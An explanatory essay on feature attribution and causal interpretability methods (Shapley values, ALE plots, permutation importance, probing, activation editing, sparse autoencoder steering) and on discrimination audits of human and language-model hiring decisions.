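Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use three examples to argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are suitable for explaining how a particular model works, and conditional values are suitable when the model is only a tool for learning about the world.

In the first example, Chen and colleagues used health survey data from 25,535 people to train a linear model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it gained importance and the other features lost some. They suggest that this calculation could help detect when a model depends on a sensitive feature that its developers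 excluded, but acknowledge that simpler correlation checks could also find proxies for that feature.

The second example is about loan applicants who want to know how to improve their chances. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking.

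This result follows almost directly from the definitions. In such a model, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is also how much the log odds of default fall when the feature is set to its mean. The ranking therefore starts with the changes that lower the predicted risk most. Interventional values correctly identify which entries on the form raised the score. They are less reliable as advice, because applicants can't change some features, such as their age, and changing others may have side effects. Someone who takes a second job to raise their income may also have to report a shorter time in their current employment.

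In the third example, the aim is to find which genes affect how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to use only a few features, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The ranking based on conditional Shapley values contained more of the 40 chosen genes at every list length.

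Lasso often keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. Suppose gene A affects the response, gene B does not, their correlation is 0.9, and the model uses only B. If both genes are one standard deviation above their means and B's coefficient is 1, the interventional values are 0 for A and 1 for B. The conditional values are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, which puts A on the list of genes worth testing. B still ranks above A, and only a laboratory experiment can show which gene affects the response.

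Like conditional values, an Elastic Net can spread credit among correlated genes, because this kind of regression tends to share weight among correlated features. Chen and colleagues trained one and found that its interventional values recovered more true genes than the Lasso model's. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

### Plots of a feature's effect

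The same choice arises when an analyst plots a model's output against one feature. To make a partial dependence plot, the analyst sets the feature to a given value in every row of the dataset, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. The plot shows the mean output under intervention. The analyst can instead average the outputs over only the rows whose actual value is close to the given one, which shows the association. For f = x1 and a correlation of 0.8 between x1 and x2, the partial dependence plot for x2 is flat, while the second plot is a line with slope 0.8.

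In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) criticise partial dependence plots because they include unrealistic rows. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, such a plot depends on the model's predictions for pregnant men. But they warn against leaving the unrealistic rows out of the average, because the plot would then attribute one feature's effects to another, as in the line with slope 0.8.

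Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots largely avoid both problems. The analyst divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. For the rows in each interval, they move the feature from the interval's lower end to its upper end, leave everything else unchanged, and average the change in output. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve. Each row changes only slightly, so it stays fairly realistic. Because the method compares each row with itself, a feature that the model doesn't use gets a flat line.

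An ALE plot can still differ from a partial dependence plot if the features interact. For f = x1 × x2 with the same correlation, the partial dependence plot for x2 is flat, because x1 is positive in half the rows and negative in the other half. The ALE curve is 0.4 × x2², a U shape, because x1 usually has the same sign as x2. The curve describes small changes to natural rows, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone moved x2 from −2 to 2 in a single row.

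### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature by shuffling that feature's column at random and recording how much the error rises. Shuffling breaks the feature's link with the other columns, so the method is interventional and tests the model on unrealistic rows.

Two common alternatives are to redraw the feature from its distribution given the other features, which keeps the rows realistic, and to remove the feature and train a new model. The table shows the rise in mean squared error for the worked example, assuming the true label is also x1.

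| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column | 2 | 0 |
| Redraw it given the other feature | 0.72 | 0 |
| Remove it and retrain | 0.36 | 0 |

Unlike conditional Shapley values, the second method gives x2 no credit, because it redraws only x2, which the model doesn't use. But both alternatives reduce the importance of x1, since x2 contains much of the same information. If the correlation were 1, both would give x1 an importance of zero, even though the model's output depends only on x1. They measure how much x1 adds to what the other features provide. This is useful for deciding whether to collect x1 in future, but it can greatly understate how much the model relies on x1.

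Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on simulated data with ten features, where the label was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Features x1 to x5 had equal weights, and x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling made x1 and x2 look more important than x3, x4 and x5, and often more important than a feature with a weight 20% larger. The ranking was correct with linear regression. Shuffling therefore causes these errors only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible enough to behave unpredictably outside its training data.

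In a second simulation, only x1 affected the label, but a random forest's output also varied with x2 in regions with no training data. A tree can separate high values of x1 from low ones by splitting on x2 instead, since the two rise together. Hooker and Mentch count the resulting importance of x2 as an error, and it is one if the aim is to learn what determines the label. But the forest does respond to x2, so shuffling correctly describes the forest, though it partly describes how the forest treats inputs it may never receive.

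They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important when they only shuffled its values, but as quite unimportant when they then retrained the model, probably because features such as the season carry similar information. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) continues this criticism and proposes three measures that reduce or eliminate unrealistic inputs, including a restricted form of ALE plot.

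### Current practice

Recent versions of widely used programs compute interventional Shapley values by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), while existing programs for conditional importance lack confidence intervals with proven coverage. Researchers have not agreed on which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and estimates it with models pretrained on many tables.

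In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of literature mostly up to 2024, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the two versions as answers to different questions. For tabular data, they recommend reporting interventional values by default and discussing conditional ones when features have a meaningful structural relationship, for example when one is a function of another. They also propose a reporting checklist that requires researchers to state how they filled in missing features. They argue that if two explanations of a prediction filled in missing features differently, the disagreement between them reflects the methods and reveals little about the model.

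People who use the explanations may prefer the simplest version. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several kinds of Shapley value and found one that draws every missing feature separately, ignoring all correlations, the clearest. This version also produces the most unrealistic inputs, so an explanation's clarity is a poor guide to whether it answers the intended question.

Neither version makes the ranking of correlated features stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete, and it extends the result to conditional values. In the worked example, a model that computes f = x1 has conditional values of 0.6 and 0.4 for the input (1, 1), and one that computes f = x2 has 0.4 and 0.6. If both models predict the label equally well, chance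 in training may determine which one a developer gets. Each ranking correctly describes its own model, but a scientist who trained only one of them could mistake its ranking for a fact about the data.

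## Reading an attribute inside a model and changing it there

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them on. Anyone with access to the network can record and overwrite these activations, so researchers can study an attribute inside a model in the same two ways as before. They can observe how the activations vary with the attribute across natural inputs, or they can change the activations and run the rest of the network.

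A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's activations. To build one for gender in a model that scores CVs, a researcher runs the model on many CVs, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict each candidate's gender from them. If the probe does well on new CVs, the activations contain information about gender.

The model may still not use that information. Suppose a layer has two activations, h1 and h2, where h2 is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the model's score is 3 × h1. A probe can read gender perfectly from h2, but changing h2 never changes the score. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that suggest this happens in practice: probes can beat chance even when their labels are meaningless noise, and models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

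"Counterfactual probing" can refer to two experiments. One tests the whole model on edited inputs, such as a CV with a different name. The other keeps the input the same, edits the activations along a direction that a probe has found, and runs the later layers on the result. Editing activations avoids the difficulty of rewriting a text or redrawing a face, but it measures only how the later layers respond to whatever the probe's direction encodes. If a first name and a women's college both indicate gender on a CV, one edit to the activations may change what the model has inferred from both, while an edit to the text changes only the rewritten words.

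### Erasing an attribute

The simplest edit removes an attribute from the activations. A linear probe reads the attribute along a direction w, which we can take to have length 1. Subtracting the activation's component in that direction gives

h − (w·h) w

If h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w·h = 2 and the new activation is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along w. The probe's output is now the same for every input. A newly trained probe may still predict the attribute from another direction, so the researcher removes that direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

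Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT, a small language model. They removed one grammatical property at a time from its final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. They left the words it had to predict visible in the input, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as they had removed for each property.

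| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11% | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13% | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 32% | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 86% | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
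| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, a possibility that editing the last layer cannot test.

They conclude more generally that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the model needs the property. In the table, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the fall in word accuracy is about −0.09. Raw accuracy is a poor measure of what a probe has found, though. The probe for named entities is right 94% of the time, but always guessing the most common label would be right 86% of the time. If we rank the properties by how far each probe beats such guessing, the correlation with the fall in word accuracy is about +0.77. Six properties are too few for either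 correlation to be reliable, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence.

The large effects in the table are also doubtful. BERT's activation for each word has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, whichever directions they are. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. There, removing random directions did more damage than INLP for two of the three, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used those two.

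They then tried more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation of words with that label and the average of the rest, so it removes 41 directions for grammatical role instead of hundreds. LEACE also removes few directions, and it provably removes everything a linear probe could read. After LEACE, word accuracy was 87% for grammatical role, 71% for fine parts of speech and 90% for coarse ones, compared with about 94% after removing as many random directions. So BERT does use these properties, but removing grammatical role lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points, not 87. That is a smaller drop than from removing fine parts of speech, the reverse of the order INLP had given.

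### Setting an attribute to another value

Erasing an attribute can show that a model needs it, but not whether the model uses it correctly. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) therefore changed an attribute's value. The attribute was whether a word is inside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love is happy", a reader who thought the final verb belonged inside the clause "the officers love" would expect "are" instead of "is". The researchers trained probes on BERT to read whether a word is inside such a clause, which gave eight directions. With the final verb missing, they edited the activation at its position so that the probes either all classified it as inside the clause or all classified it as outside.

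The edit changes only the vector's components along the eight directions. It multiplies the size of each component by four and sets its sign to match "inside" or "outside". For example, if negative means outside, a component of −0.5 becomes +2 for "inside" and −2 for "outside". If BERT follows English grammar, the "inside" edit should make "are" more likely, and the "outside" edit should make "is" more likely.

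In BERT, the edits changed the verb as grammar requires only in the middle layers, although probes could read the clause boundary in every layer. General damage to the activations is an unlikely explanation, because the two edits had opposite effects on the verb, as Ravfogel and colleagues had predicted. They had also trained the probes only on sentences in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and the plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode number itself. In one version of BERT, directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked to a considerable extent on other types.

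An edit can fail even when the model uses the attribute, because the probe may have found the wrong representation. In a similar experiment on sentences with two possible readings, *What if This Modified That?* (2021) found that edits based on a probe with several layers shifted the predicted words more successfully than edits based on a linear probe.

### Features chosen by one measure and used by the other

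Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for attributes without training a probe for each one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and people can often name what it responds to, such as a language or a topic. On any given input, most features are inactive, meaning they contribute nothing to the sum.

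Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used such features to analyze a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They instructed the model, Gemma-2-9B, to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They ranked its features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only in alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. When they repeated the experiment on resampled data, the first two figures were closer, at 10.5% and 5.9%. The gap is also partly a result of the design, since they chose the shared features because the model's answer is sensitive to them.

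*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a mismatch of this kind in common practice. Researchers usually find the features behind a behaviour by correlation, looking for those that are more active when the behaviour occurs. They then intervene on these features by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, or by ablation, which removes the feature's contribution.

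Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance method that uses only natural activations and outputs ranked one feature first, but ablating that feature hardly changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large as the first. Guo and colleagues chose this example by a rule that required a result in their favour, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

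### What natural activations cannot determine

Guo and colleagues prove that natural activations do not determine the effect of an edit outside the directions those activations span. Suppose two prompts give the activations (h1, h2) = (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the model's outputs are 0 and 1. The function F = h1 + t × h2 matches both outputs for any value of t. Steering by adding 1 to h2 changes the output by t, which could be any number. The same problem arises when two input features always agree.

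In general, let V be the space spanned by the differences between natural activations. If the average edit is not in V, then for any number c there is a function that matches the model on all natural activations and for which the edit has average effect c. Every correlation, regression or significance test on the natural data gives the same result for all these functions. Assuming that the model is smooth does not narrow down the effect, because the functions differ only by a linear term, which is smooth.

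How often the theorem matters depends on the amount of data. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by answer and length so that differences between answers would not affect the comparison. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the natural activations in a group spanned at most ten directions, while the models use between 768 and 4,096 numbers for each word or word fragment. About 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside that span. With enough varied prompts, the natural activations might span every direction, and the theorem would no longer apply.

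Access to the model removes this obstacle. For each prompt, a single backward pass through the network calculates the gradient, which lists the output's slope along each activation. In the example above, the slope along h2 is t. Guo and colleagues multiply each prompt's edit by its gradient and average the products over prompts. They call the result the attribution, and it approximates the average effect of the edit if the edit is small.

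### Three reasons for the gap

Even where natural data cover the edit, a prediction based on correlation can be wrong. To explain why, Guo and colleagues compare the attribution with the prediction of a probe that, unlike those above, predicts the model's output. The probe is a linear regression on one score, which measures how far the activation at the last position in the prompt points in the feature's direction. Its slope measures the association between that score and the output.

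Let Δ be the edit on a given prompt and u its average, and let g be the gradient on that prompt and γ its average. The attribution is

α = average of Δ·g = u·γ + e

where e is the covariance between the edit and the gradient, that is, the average of (Δ − u)·(g − γ).

The probe's prediction needs two more quantities. An edit changes the probe's score by some amount, and v is the change in all the activations that accompanies such a change in score across natural prompts. Let b be the slopes from a regression of the output on all the activations. The probe then predicts an effect of ρ = v·b. Adding and subtracting v·γ splits the gap into three terms:

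ρ − α = v·(b − γ) + (v − u)·γ − e

The term v·(b − γ) comes from curvature, because a straight line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's response at each prompt. The term (v − u)·γ comes from omitted coordinates and corresponds to omitted-variable bias in a regression. It arises when the edit leaves alone activations that naturally move with the score, or changes activations that don't. The last term, e, arises when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. It is zero for steering, which adds the same amount on every prompt, but can be nonzero for ablation, which removes more where the feature is more active.

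Guo and colleagues give a small example of each:

| Source of the gap | Natural activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction ρ | Attribution α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1 | h³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted coordinates | h1 = h2 | h2 | add 1 to h1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit varies with sensitivity | 0 or 2 | h²/4 | set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last row, the output is flat at h = 0, where the edit does nothing, and steepest at h = 2, where the edit is large. The probe's prediction leaves out this relationship because it multiplies the average edit by the average slope. The prediction still happens to match the real effect, since setting h to 0 changes the output by 0 on one prompt and by −1 on the other, an average of −0.5. The attribution is too large because it extends the slope at h = 2 all the way down to 0. The three terms therefore explain why the probe and the gradient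 disagree, but finding out which is closer to the real effect requires an intervention.

### The size of the gap in four models

Guo and colleagues ran such interventions on four language models, using eleven tasks that included naming capital cities, finding the last letter of a word and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. The output was the log probability of the correct answer. For steering, the table shows the median size of the attribution as a share of the probe's coefficient. It also shows how often each method predicted the right sign when they ablated a single feature.

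| Model | Attribution as share of coefficient | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

Noisy coefficients from such small groups could make these shares look too low, but probably not this low. When Guo and colleagues simulated data in which the true coefficient equalled the attribution, the median shares were between 6.7% and 22.6%, well above the observed shares. For features chosen because their coefficients were large, the gradient predicted the effect of a small steering step almost perfectly, while the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times too large.

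The probe gets the sign wrong more than half the time, partly because of how signs are scored. It reads only the last position in the prompt. If a feature is never active there, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong sign. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable attribution under ablation but a predicted change of almost zero, nearly always because they were inactive at the last position. Probes that average over all positions seldom have this problem, but their signs still differed from the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. They also overestimated the size of the effects.

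The gradient prediction becomes inaccurate when the edit is large. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a feature's highest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the features from the importance method, depending on the model. At five times that amount, this rose to 65% to 74%. The larger amount also changed the model's answer more often, with the first word or word fragment of its preferred answer changing in 30% to 68% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% at the smaller amount. Steering a model to a different answer may therefore require an edit too large for the gradient to predict its effect accurately. Even for these large edits, the attribution was nearly always closer to the measured response than the coefficient was.

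The choice of measure also affects which features a researcher would pick. In all 28 combinations of model and task tested, ablating a whole set of features chosen by attribution had a larger effect on new prompts than ablating a set chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficient. This test favors attribution, which selects features for their effect. Attribution also beat the importance method from the Turkish example in 23 of the 28 combinations, but that result is too uneven to rule out chance in the choice of tasks.

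### Dormant pathways

A successful edit can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that editing a direction can activate pathways that the model does not normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden activations:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The activation h3 carries the signal. The activation h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and h2 is connected to the output but dormant, since it is always 0.

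Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter wants the network to behave as if it were 5. They use patching, which replaces the activation's component along some direction with the component from another input, in this case 5. Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. But patching along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two inputs produce different values of h1, and the patch adds half of that difference to h2, which affects the output. An experimenter who saw only the output could conclude that the network stores its input in h1 and h2.

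A gradient does not reveal the problem. The slope along h2 is 2 at every natural activation, which correctly predicts the effect of changing h2, but no natural input changes h2. Guo and colleagues accept that their measure answers a narrower question than whether a feature is the mechanism behind a behaviour.

Makelov and colleagues looked for dormant pathways in GPT-2, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to "Mary", the name the model has to predict. They used an optimiser to find a direction that encodes which name came first, and patched it between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They did this in a block of neurons called an MLP layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their results. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the log odds of the correct name over the wrong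 one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the log odds favour the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by the optimiser | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer but hardly changed it in the residual stream. They regard the residual stream direction as a faithful representation of the name order.

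Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They expect even a good direction to have a disconnected part, because natural inputs usually move activations partly in directions that later layers ignore. They calculate that the check would reject h3 in the three-activation network. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an edit along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

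This number depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If the direction is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires, the output is 5 and h3 passes the check, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection. The direction between h1 and h2 also passes, so in this network the check does not distinguish the good direction from the misleading one. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because the two directions swap roles in rotated coordinates. They consider it more meaningful in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

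Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, the best directions changed about 4% of answers in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that removes half of the model's preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer by itself.

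The first row of the table is easier to interpret than the disputed check. Replacing a layer's whole activation takes all its values from one natural input, so the edit cannot combine values within that layer that never occur together. This replacement did not reduce the preference for the correct name in the MLP layer, but it reversed the preference in the residual stream. Experimenters can make the same comparison for any attribute they can edit in the input. If changing one direction alters the output, but inserting the layer's whole activation from the edited input does not, the direction probably works through a pathway that is normally dormant, or one whose effect the rest of the layer normally cancels.

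## Audits for discrimination: unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

People object to hiring models on two grounds. A model may select a smaller share of applicants from one group than from another, which is an association between group and decision. It may also reject an applicant whom it would have accepted under a different name, which is a single-attribute effect.

Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity:

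P(selected | A=1) = P(selected | A=0)

If a classifier gives favorable decisions to every group at the same rate, the association between group and decision is zero. A practice has a disparate impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage, even if the practice looks neutral. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of their group. An auditor can look for it with a swap test, submitting the same application twice with different signs of the applicant's group and comparing the decisions.

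In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) propose another standard. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group and had everything that depends on the group changed accordingly. This standard requires the group to have no total effect on the prediction for each individual, not just on average.

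### How the standards come apart

Suppose a screening model reads an applicant's postcode but not their name or group. It selects 60% of applicants from the north of a city and 30% of those from the south. Groups X and Y are equally qualified, but 80% of X applicants live in the north and 80% of Y applicants live in the south. The selection rates are

group X: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

group Y: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

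The model passes every swap test, because changing an applicant's name or stated group never changes the decision. It still rejects Y applicants more often, because postcode is a proxy for group. An auditor who suspects this can swap the postcode instead, and will find that changing it from south to north raises an applicant's chance of selection by 30 percentage points.

Whether the model is counterfactually fair depends on why the two groups have different postcodes. If housing discrimination kept Y families in the south, many Y applicants would have lived in the north had they been members of X, so the model is not counterfactually fair. But suppose both groups live all over the city, and the employer happened to advertise to X in the north and to Y in the south. Then an applicant's group has no effect on their postcode, and the model is counterfactually fair despite its unequal selection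 rates.

Researchers have disagreed about how much counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that they are different standards. If nothing influences both a person's group and their other features, and the applicants are a fair sample of each group, counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates. The reverse does not hold, because a model that selects the best half of one group and the worst half of the other has equal rates, but many applicants would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group.

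Equal selection rates can also hide a penalty that applies to everyone in a group. Suppose 40% of X applicants and 90% of Y applicants have a relevant certificate. A model selects 70% of X applicants with the certificate and 30% of those without it. For Y applicants, it selects 50% of those with the certificate and 10% of those without it. Both groups have a selection rate of 46%, but every Y applicant's chance of selection would be 20 percentage points higher with an X name.

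Some models can satisfy one standard only by violating another. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer sets prices by predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer predicts accidents from car colour alone, it will overcharge people of that race. Its pricing still satisfies fairness through unawareness, which requires only that a model not use the protected attribute.

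Let G be 1 for people of that race and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, and let the preference for red be R = G + U. An insurer who knows R and G can base the price on R − G, which equals U. This price is counterfactually fair because a change of race changes R and G by the same amount. But it fails a swap test, because changing the race on the form without changing the car changes the price. In this example, no linear price that uses R can pass both tests.

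### The CV experiment

Economists developed the swap test to study human employers. Surveys of workers can show that Black Americans earn less than white Americans with similar recorded skills, but employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, and these may explain the gap.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by inventing the applicants. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 CVs, usually four to an advertisement. They randomly gave half the CVs distinctively white names and the other half distinctively Black names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name increased callbacks by about as much as eight more years of experience.

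In this first well-known experiment of its kind with American employers, a better CV raised the callback rate for white names from 8.50% to 10.79%. The rate for Black names rose only from 6.19% to 6.70%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The effect of a name therefore depended on the rest of the application.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned addresses at random within each city. Applicants from wealthier, more educated or whiter neighbourhoods got more callbacks, whatever their names. The employers were responding to a proxy like the one in the postcode example. In a segregated city, this would lower the callback rate of real Black applicants even at a firm that ignored names.

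### What a name conveys

A name can suggest a person's social class as well as their race. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people about 1,000 names. On average, respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. In one of the five surveys, the researchers stated the named person's highest qualification. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class, although the gap was much smaller when the named person had an Ivy League degree.

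Bertrand and Mullainathan had anticipated this objection and used birth records to find out how educated the mothers of children with each name were. If employers were reacting to class, names from more educated families should have received more callbacks, but mothers' education and callbacks were negatively correlated within each combination of race and sex. This is weak evidence, because each group had only about nine names and the researchers sent only about 70 CVs for each male name. Crabtree and colleagues add that birth records may be a poor guide to what people assume about a name.

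Some evidence also supports using names. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, tested the assumption with many aliases. Crabtree and colleagues cite their study among those suggesting that the people in such experiments do not respond to signs of class.

Choosing names that suggest a higher class doesn't solve the problem. Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to perceive a name as Black if, like Jalen or Nia, it is more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. Using these names would weaken the signal of race along with the signal of class.

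An employer who assumes that an applicant named Lakisha is poor because she is Black is treating her differently because of her race, and an audit should count this. But if the employer would react the same way to a white applicant whose name suggests poverty, part of the measured gap is an effect of class. An experiment could separate the effects of race and class by including white names that people associate with a lower class.

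### Language models and real applicants

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues measured both unequal outcomes and unequal treatment on the same applications in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). They obtained the CVs and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and asked GPT-3.5 to rate each one from 1 to 5.

The audit first compared selection rates among the real applicants. If the district had selected only those with a rating of 5, it would have chosen women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, it would have chosen white applicants more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates of the larger differences were all imprecise. Even a precise estimate would not have shown whether the model favoured a group or that group's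 applicants were better qualified.

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. They changed the names, titles, pronouns and colleges, but chose the colleges independently of the group. Eight models from 2023 and early 2024 generally rated the female versions above the male ones and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions above the white ones. These differences, which the researchers call moderate, were at most about 0.2 standard deviations.

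The name effect therefore favoured minority applicants, although a cut-off of 4 would have favoured white ones. Both can be true because the real applications differed in much more than names. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender hardly changed the ratios of selection rates, as one would expect if names mattered much less than the rest of the application.

The redacted applications still contained information about race and gender, since a simple classifier could predict both quite accurately. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports a similar result for 620 CVs. With language skills held constant, the rest of the text still revealed ethnocultural background, with an overall recovery rate of 0.757. As with a probe, being able to recover this information doesn't prove that a screening model uses it.

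### Newer models and changed decisions

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a larger audit, found a similar pattern in newer models. It gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in having a Black or a white name. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The audit tested gender in the same way. The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points, where a positive number favours white or male candidates.

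| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Every model released since 2024 either favoured Black names or had no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' training after 2023 caused it. In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues also suspect this kind of training.

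The evidence for a reversal is weak, however, because the larger audit included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. In the Texas study, a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2024 favoured women and minorities. Either the model changed between versions, or its preference depends on the task and the documents. If it depends on the task, the audit can't establish that older models generally favoured white candidates.

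The average gaps also don't show how often the name changed the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). It chose the white name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, and the gap of 2.12 points is the difference between these counts as a percentage of all pairs. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but gave different answers in 15% of pairs. Every model with no significant gap still gave different answers in at least 547 pairs.

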